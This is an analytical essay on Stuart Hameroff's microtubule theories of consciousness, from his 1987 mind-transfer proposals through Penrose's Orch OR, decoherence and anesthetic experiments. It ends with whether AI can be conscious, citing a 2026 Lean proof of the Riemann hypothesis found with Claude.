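Hameroff suggests three tools for the reading: laser interferometry, electroacoustical probes that scan the surface of the brain, and self-copying nanoprobes that attach to chosen tubulins and MAPs as antibodies would. Interferometry detects tiny movements from the way light waves reinforce or cancel one another. But visible light cannot separate details closer than about 400 nanometers, the length of 50 tubulins, so a laser would measure the average of many tubulins. Nanoprobes could avoid this by touching each tubulin directly, but an antibody is larger than a tubulin, and a coat of such probes would crowd out the MAPs and obstruct the cell's transport.

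A transfer would also have to handle the quantity of information, which Hameroff puts at 10¹⁵ tubulins and 10²⁴ changes of state a second. He does not explain the number of tubulins. At 10⁷ per neuron, it would cover 100 million neurons, only a thousandth of the brain's total.

A snapshot of that many tubulins would take 10¹⁵ bits, which is also Feynman's estimate for all the world's books. That is about 125 terabytes, which a handful of hard drives can now hold. Recording every change would mean storing a billion times as much data each second. It might also fatally overheat the patient. If light carried the information out at one infrared photon per change, the beam would need about 200,000 watts, or 10,000 times the power the brain uses.

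In the group's model, a snapshot might be enough, because the rule determines every later state from the present one. But the probes would have to record the states of all the tubulins within the same nanosecond, or the copy would mix old states with new. They would also have to record the MAPs, because in the group's 1990 simulations a network's learning was stored in the positions of its MAP links. A copy of the tubulin states alone would omit that learning.

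Hameroff writes about deciphering the content of the mind but gives no method. Nobody knows which pattern of tubulin states, if any, corresponds to a memory or a feeling. Making an exact copy might not require deciphering, just as someone can copy a text in a language they can't read. But it would require a way to write each state into the receiver, and the plan doesn't include one.

Measurements have improved since 1987 but are still far from what the plan requires. Biologists can tag microtubules with fluorescent molecules and watch them grow and shrink in living neurons, which shows where the tubes are but not what state each tubulin is in. On his website's *Orch OR* page, Hameroff lists other experiments, mostly on microtubules outside cells. At Princeton, for example, Greg Scholes and Aarat Kalra measured how far energy from a laser travels along them. Hameroff also reports that Anirban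 Bandyopadhyay's group has detected megahertz and gigahertz signals at the scalp. Even if microtubules produce those signals, each signal combines the activity of an enormous number of tubulins and so doesn't reveal their individual states.

### A synthetic receiver and a biological one

Hameroff proposes two devices that might receive the mind. One is a synthetic array of nanoscale automata that might use superconducting materials. The other is a biological array of 10¹⁵ or more genetically engineered tubulins assembled into interconnected microtubules. On his website, Hameroff mentions only the biological one, writing that the book "suggested downloading consciousness into microtubule arrays". The omission matters because a synthetic array could house a mind only if consciousness depended on the pattern of states rather than on the protein that carries it, a possibility Hameroff was willing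 to consider in 1987.

The biological array would contain proteins made from the person's own genes, to reunite heredity and experience, which Hameroff regarded as the two sources of a mind's content. It would also be highly unstable. People would have to control its chemistry, hormones and drugs, work that Hameroff thought could become a new branch of anesthesiology. The instability is hard to reconcile with his hope that a mind could exist there indefinitely, because the information in any part of the array that broke down would be lost.

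A large array might also collapse under its own weight. Hameroff proposed reinforcing it with metal, combining it with synthetic machines, or putting it in orbit, where people with terminal illnesses could deposit their minds in "consciousness vaults". But a tubulin molecule has only about 110,000 times the mass of a hydrogen atom, so 10¹⁵ of them weigh a fifth of a milligram, about as much as a grain of sand. Gravity would matter only for far larger arrays. Hameroff did want larger ones, because he expected "enhanced cooperative resonance" to give the minds inside a consciousness of far greater magnitude.

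He also imagined many minds mingling in a single array, which would end loneliness but raise new social and political issues. The model suggests a more basic difficulty, because each tubulin responds to whatever neighbors it has. When two people's patterns met in the same lattice, each would alter the other, and nothing in the rule would keep the minds distinct or let anyone separate them afterward.

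### Moravec's easier target

Hameroff mentions earlier visions, including those of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose plan for mind transfer appeared in *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life*, an article adapted from that book, Moravec (1989) imagines a patient who stays awake while a robot surgeon places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The instruments measure signals among the neurons in the top layer. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer's behavior and adjusts the program until its signals match those of the tissue almost perfectly.

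The patient can then press a button that lets the program temporarily replace the tissue. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer.

Moravec used the retina to estimate the computing power required. About a million nerve fibers leave the eye, each carrying ten results a second, and computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. That makes a billion instructions a second for the retina. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10¹³ instructions a second.

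Hameroff's figure of 10²⁴ changes of state a second is 100 billion times Moravec's. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because an instruction is not the same thing as a change of state. The fastest supercomputers now perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, over 100,000 times Moravec's figure and roughly a millionth of Hameroff's.

Hameroff's premise also undermines the test that makes Moravec's surgery look safe. Moravec's surgeon can ignore the inside of a neuron as long as the signals match. But if microtubules influence when a neuron fires, a simulation could match the neuron's signals throughout the test and still go wrong a week later, because it lacked the internal pattern that would have changed the neuron's response. With 10⁷ bits in each neuron, nobody could test every possible pattern. If microtubules instead contribute to consciousness without affecting the signals,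 the patient would press the button and report no difference while losing consciousness layer by layer, and no one would be able to tell.

Moravec assumed that the signals were enough. There is good evidence that they matter, though, and his plan at least compares the copy with the original at every stage, which Hameroff's does not.

### Would the copy be the same person?

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes between replacing the brain's parts gradually and scanning the brain to load the result into a computer. Moravec's surgery is gradual replacement. Hameroff's plan is closer to scanning and loading, and nothing in it destroys the original brain. The steps he describes would copy the mind, although he writes of people depositing their minds, as if the mind moved. A terminally ill patient could therefore make the deposit, wake up in the same body and still die of the illness.

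Someone who thinks that a person consists of memories and character can reply that the patient lives on in the vault. But the same procedure could put copies in two vaults. The copies would soon have different experiences and be two different people, and the patient cannot be identical to both. It would be odd to say that the patient survives only if nobody makes a second copy, since what happens in one vault should not determine who is in the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity is not what matters, and that having a successor with one's memories and character can be about as good as surviving. Others think such a successor would be little comfort to the patient.

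Gradual replacement leaves no original behind, but the finished program could still be copied, and Moravec accepted that this would produce "two or more thinking, feeling versions of you". He also expected people to merge their memories with those of others until identity lost its present meaning.

Hameroff does not discuss the problem. Building the array from the patient's own genes wouldn't solve it, since identical twins share their genes and are still two people. Physics wouldn't rule out a second copy either, because the book's bits are classical, and only unknown quantum states are impossible to copy exactly.

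## Why Hameroff later denied that computers can be conscious

In the early 1990s someone asked Hameroff how computation in microtubules, even if he was right about all of it, would explain feelings such as love or pain. Hameroff recalls that he didn't know and was "slightly shaken". His enormous estimates of the brain's capacity didn't help, because they didn't explain why any number of operations should feel like something. The philosopher David Chalmers later called this question the "hard problem" of consciousness.

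The same person told him to read *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), in which Penrose argued that the mind does something no computer can do and looked for the explanation in an unfinished part of quantum physics. Hameroff lacked a mechanism to go with microtubules, and Penrose needed a structure in the brain where his mechanism might operate. Hameroff wrote to Penrose, and they met in Oxford in the autumn of 1992. About two weeks later, a friend told Hameroff that Penrose was already talking about microtubules at a conference in Cambridge. In *Consciousness in the universe* (2014), Hameroff and Penrose write that the classical models of the 1980s "faced a reductionist dead-end".

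### Penrose's argument from Gödel

Penrose's case against computers starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Suppose a mathematician's understanding amounts to following such a set of rules. If the mathematician knows the rules are sound, they can see that the Gödel statement is true, so their understanding goes beyond the rules. The same argument works for any other set of rules, so Penrose concludes that no computer program can capture the mathematician's understanding. The standard reply is that nobody can see that the statement is true without knowing that the rules are consistent. We don't know that about the rules a human brain might follow, which would be enormously complicated and could well contain errors. The mathematician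 can establish only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a computer following the rules can prove that too.

Even if the argument worked, it would show only that mathematical understanding isn't computation. It would not answer the question about love and pain, which people can feel without doing any mathematics. But it explains why Penrose wanted a physical process that no computer could reproduce. He thought the only serious candidate was the collapse of quantum states, which existing theory describes but does not explain.

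### Orchestrated objective reduction

Quantum theory allows a particle to be in a superposition, a condition in which it is in several alternative states at once, such as two different places. Nobody ever sees a chair in two places, and physicists disagree about why. In Penrose's proposal, objective reduction, superpositions collapse by themselves because of gravity. Mass curves space and time, so an object in two places would produce two different curvatures at once. Penrose thinks this is unstable, and that one alternative disappears after an average time of

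τ ≈ ħ / E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass, roughly the energy needed to pull one copy of the object away from the other against gravity. Heavier objects therefore collapse sooner. Hameroff and Penrose estimated that a single isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, but a cat for less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

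Penrose also proposed that every collapse brings a brief moment of experience, and that a non-computable influence helps select the outcome. Most collapses happen in disorganized matter and produce only meaningless "proto-consciousness". In Orch OR, synapses and MAPs tune, or orchestrate, the superpositions in microtubules. The collapse of these superpositions is a conscious moment with content, and it leaves the tubulins in definite states that influence whether the neuron fires.

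The formula gives an estimate of how much of the brain each moment would involve. Hameroff and Penrose set τ at 25 milliseconds, one cycle of a 40-per-second brain rhythm associated with consciousness. Since ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, E_G must be about 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules.

Hameroff and Penrose assumed that each atomic nucleus in a tubulin is displaced from itself by about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ meters. For one carbon nucleus, the energy is Gm²/a, or about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus and a is that distance. A tubulin has the mass of about 9,000 carbon nuclei and contributes about 10⁻⁴³ joules, so about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins would reach the threshold. They give 2 × 10¹⁰, which is close enough for such a rough calculation.

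They put 10⁹ tubulins in each neuron and supposed, by analogy with superconductors, that 0.1% of them take part. That makes a million participating tubulins per neuron, so 2 × 10¹⁰ would occupy 20,000 neurons. Hameroff was delighted, because other researchers had estimated that consciousness involves tens of thousands of neurons. But the agreement depends on numbers he was fairly free to choose. In his 1998 paper, he also arrived at 20,000 neurons, using 10⁷ tubulins per neuron with 10% taking part. When he later raised the number of tubulins, he lowered the share taking part by the same factor, so the answer didn't change.

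The energies in the 2014 review don't fit the formula either. Hameroff and Penrose give E_G as roughly 10⁻²⁹ joules for a 25-millisecond moment, but a superposition with that energy would last only about 10 microseconds.

### Decoherence

Stray interactions with the surroundings destroy superpositions, a process called decoherence. This is why engineers cool many quantum computers to near absolute zero, and why most physicists thought the brain was too warm and wet for Orch OR. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, 250 billion times too short.

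Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied that Tegmark had refuted his own model, not Orch OR. He had assumed a pattern displaced from itself by 24 nanometers, whereas in Orch OR nuclei are displaced by a few millionths of a nanometer. They also found it odd that his formula had temperature in the numerator, which would make superpositions last longer at higher temperatures. With their own assumptions, the formula gave superpositions lasting 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds. Hameroff concedes that 10⁻⁴ seconds was still too brief.

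The correction is fair for the nuclei. But in the electrical version of Orch OR, the nuclei shift because electrons move by about a nanometer, and the surroundings would also interact with the electrons' charge. That distance is only 24 times smaller than Tegmark's, rather than ten million times smaller.

Hameroff and Penrose now favor magnetic states, based on electron spin, which may be easier to isolate. They admit, however, that it is less clear how spin would displace nuclei, and without displaced mass the superposition would not collapse soon enough. The theory therefore requires a superposition that involves several nanograms of matter but hardly interacts with its surroundings.

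In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose also proposed a way to shorten the time a superposition must last. Two states vibrating at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz produce a beat of 40 cycles a second, as two slightly mistuned strings do. The superposition might then need to last only 10⁻⁸ seconds. But a faster collapse requires more mass. Scaling up their own figures gives 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins. If each neuron contributed 0.1% of its tubulins, that would take 50 billion neurons, half of those in the brain. Hameroff and Penrose give a figure of a billion neurons, which would be enough only if each contributed about 5% of its tubulins.

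They cite Anirban Bandyopadhyay's measurements of microtubules as support, treating a resonance at 10 kilohertz as evidence of coherence lasting 10⁻⁴ seconds. But that is the time one vibration takes, and it doesn't show how long a superposition lasts. Resonance can also occur without superposition, as it does in a tuning fork.

### Light and anesthetics

Hameroff and Penrose later organized experiments with a $230,000 grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. They planned to look for quantum optical effects in microtubules and then see whether anesthetics dampened them. Hameroff says failure at either step would have falsified Orch OR.

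In Aristide Dogariu's laboratory at the University of Central Florida, researchers shone brief pulses of blue light on tubulin and on microtubules. Tubulin took hundreds of milliseconds to re-emit half the light, and microtubules took more than a second. The anesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened the delay, but a chemically related, non-anesthetic anticonvulsant did not.

The anticonvulsant was a good control, but it was only one drug. The long delay is weaker evidence than it sounds, because glow-in-the-dark paint also holds light for a long time without anything like a quantum computation. Hameroff attributes the effect to superradiance, in which molecules emit light collectively, but superradiance normally speeds up emission rather than delaying it.

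In the laser experiments at Princeton, Kalra and Scholes excited tryptophan, one of tubulin's building blocks. The energy traveled farther than conventional theory predicted, and both anesthetics reduced the spread. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, they reported a distance of 6.6 nanometers, less than the length of one tubulin. Orch OR needs a single quantum state to extend across thousands of neurons.

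These experiments make it more plausible that anesthetics affect the electrons in microtubules, but they don't show that this effect causes unconsciousness. Hameroff's group planned a better test, comparing many anesthetics to see whether their potency in microtubules matched their potency in patients. Even a perfect match would only be a correlation, like the one between anesthetics' potency and their solubility in olive oil.

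The dispute was still open in 2026. Hameroff and Penrose discussed the theory together in Eagleman (2025), *Is consciousness related to quantum physics?* Supporters now rely heavily on the drug experiments in rats and mice, but nobody has demonstrated a superposition of the required size and duration in the microtubules of a living neuron.

### Whether collapse explains feeling

The person who asked how computation could explain love or pain could also ask how collapse explains them. In their review, Hameroff and Penrose treat proto-conscious experience as an irreducible feature of the universe, perhaps as basic as mass, spin or charge. They therefore assume that collapse feels like something, without explaining why.

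Physics has to take some things as basic, and we accept that it doesn't explain why electric charge exists. But Hameroff could have treated feeling as basic in 1987 by declaring that every change of state in a tubulin comes with a brief feeling. The classical model would then have had an answer to the hard problem without any quantum physics.

Collapse has some advantages over that version. One collapse involves all the superposed tubulins at once, which might explain why sights and sounds belong to a single experience, and the formula gives the time at which each moment occurs. But collapse happens everywhere, in rocks as well as brains. Orch OR distinguishes a mind from a rock by the fact that the brain's collapses are organized and process information, so the theory still relies on something like computation, though computation alone is no longer enough.

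| | *Ultimate Computing* | Orch OR |
|---|---|---|
| Site | microtubules | microtubules |
| State of a tubulin | always definite | sometimes a superposition |
| Basis of consciousness | information processing | orchestrated collapse |
| What selects the next state | neighboring tubulins | partly a non-computable influence |
| Classical machine | might house a mind | cannot be conscious |
| Mind in a microtubule array | possible | possible |

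### The two receivers under the new theory

Hameroff kept the last entry in the table. When he reposted the book's final chapter in 2009, he wrote in the Lifeboat Foundation article that it "in retrospect also applies to quantum processes". He still thought arrays of microtubules could preserve a person's consciousness.

By Orch OR's numbers, the biological array would be large enough. If 0.1% of its 10¹⁵ tubulins entered superposition, the resulting 10¹² would be 50 times as many as a 25-millisecond conscious moment requires. The array would still need isolation from its surroundings and something to take the place of synapses in orchestrating the collapse.

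The book's synthetic receiver is an array of nanoscale automata. If these are always in definite states, nothing in the receiver could go through an orchestrated collapse, however well it imitated the brain. One reader of the 2009 article objected that a computer can simulate quantum mechanics, but E_G depends on the mass that is actually in two places, and simulating a brain doesn't put the brain's mass in two places.

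The superconducting materials suggested in the book might allow superpositions, but those superpositions would also have to displace enough mass. In 1998 Hameroff wrote that the quantum computers then planned would superpose only ions, electrons and other small things. A conscious one would need to superpose nanograms of matter and finish its computation by objective reduction. He called this formidable but possible, and said such a device "may hold the only promise for conscious computers".

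Penrose did not sign that paper. But in their joint review, Hameroff and Penrose consider it conceivable that sentient creatures have evolved on the surfaces of neutron stars, so neither restricts consciousness to microtubules. Their objection applies to machines that only compute, not to every artificial device.

### Why a quantum state cannot be copied

If the mind depends on superpositions, copying it becomes harder. Suppose a machine turns one tubulin in state 0 into two in state 0, written 00, and one in state 1 into 11. Quantum states evolve linearly, so what happens to a superposition is the sum of what would happen to its parts. Given the superposition a(0) + b(1), where a and b are the weights of the two states, the machine produces

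a(00) + b(11)

Two separate copies of the original would instead be

a²(00) + ab(01) + ab(10) + b²(11)

The two results can agree only if a or b is zero, in which case there was no superposition to copy. Measuring the tubulin first doesn't help, because a measurement gives only 0 or 1 and destroys the superposition without revealing the weights. Someone who already knows the weights can prepare as many copies of the state as they like, but nobody would know the weights for a living brain.

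Quantum teleportation can still move an unknown state, by recreating it elsewhere and destroying the original. A patient who teleported their mind into one of the book's orbiting vaults would leave no duplicate behind, and nobody could put the same state in two vaults. This would remove the classical plan's problem of two successors.

The protection may be slight, however. In Orch OR, each collapse leaves the tubulins in definite states, which Hameroff and Penrose suggest encode memory. The theorem doesn't prevent copying definite states, so a scan between conscious moments could in principle capture the person's memories and miss only a superposition that would have lasted 25 milliseconds anyway. Most people would not think they had lost much. If that is right, two vaults could again hold two people with the same past.

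By about 2015 Hameroff doubted that the usual route to mind transfer would work. In *Is your brain really a computer, or is it a quantum orchestra*, he wrote that researchers had simulated the 302 neurons of a roundworm, but that the simulated worm lay there even when prodded. He concluded that something was missing. That may be so, but a map of connections leaves out much ordinary biology, such as the strength of each connection, so the failure is not evidence for quantum effects in particular.

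### Consciousness and intelligence in AI

Aaronson (2016), in *Can computers become conscious?*, reports that the default answer among computer scientists is "obviously yes", since people are themselves machines governed by physics. Hameroff agrees that physics governs the brain but disagrees about which physical processes matter, so he regularly opposes people who expect conscious machines. Danaylov (2013), in *Dr. Stuart Hameroff*, recalls that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, usually mild-mannered, went out of his way at a conference to call Orch OR totally wrong.

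According to the host's notes for Hunt, *Stuart Hameroff on Pleasure, Evolution, Microtubules and Consciousness*, a podcast from April 2025, Hameroff still holds that silicon computers cannot be conscious, but that quantum computers using organic molecules might be the future. This is close to his 1998 position, except that he now favors organic molecules as the material.

In another remark that year he went further, saying there will therefore be no artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. That follows only if general intelligence requires consciousness, which Hameroff had earlier denied. In the comments under the Lifeboat Foundation article in 2009, he wrote, "We have excellent AI cognitive systems now, but not conscious systems." He thought consciousness depended on quantum effects that intelligence did not need, and said either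 could exist without the other. His example was driving to work while daydreaming, when he drove safely but was not really conscious of the road.

The missing step could come from Penrose's Gödel argument that computers cannot have the understanding mathematicians have. But if outstanding mathematics required that understanding, computers should have struggled to produce any. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

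The result doesn't refute the Gödel argument, which concerns statements that a given set of rules cannot prove, because this proof follows Lean's rules. Alpöge also guided the approach at first, so a defender of Penrose could say that a human supplied the understanding. But Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It is now hard to maintain that a machine without consciousness must fall short in mathematics, the field from which Penrose drew his argument, though general intelligence covers much more than mathematics.

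None of this is evidence about whether Claude feels anything. If Hameroff was right in 2009 that intelligence can exist without consciousness, a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis without experiencing anything.
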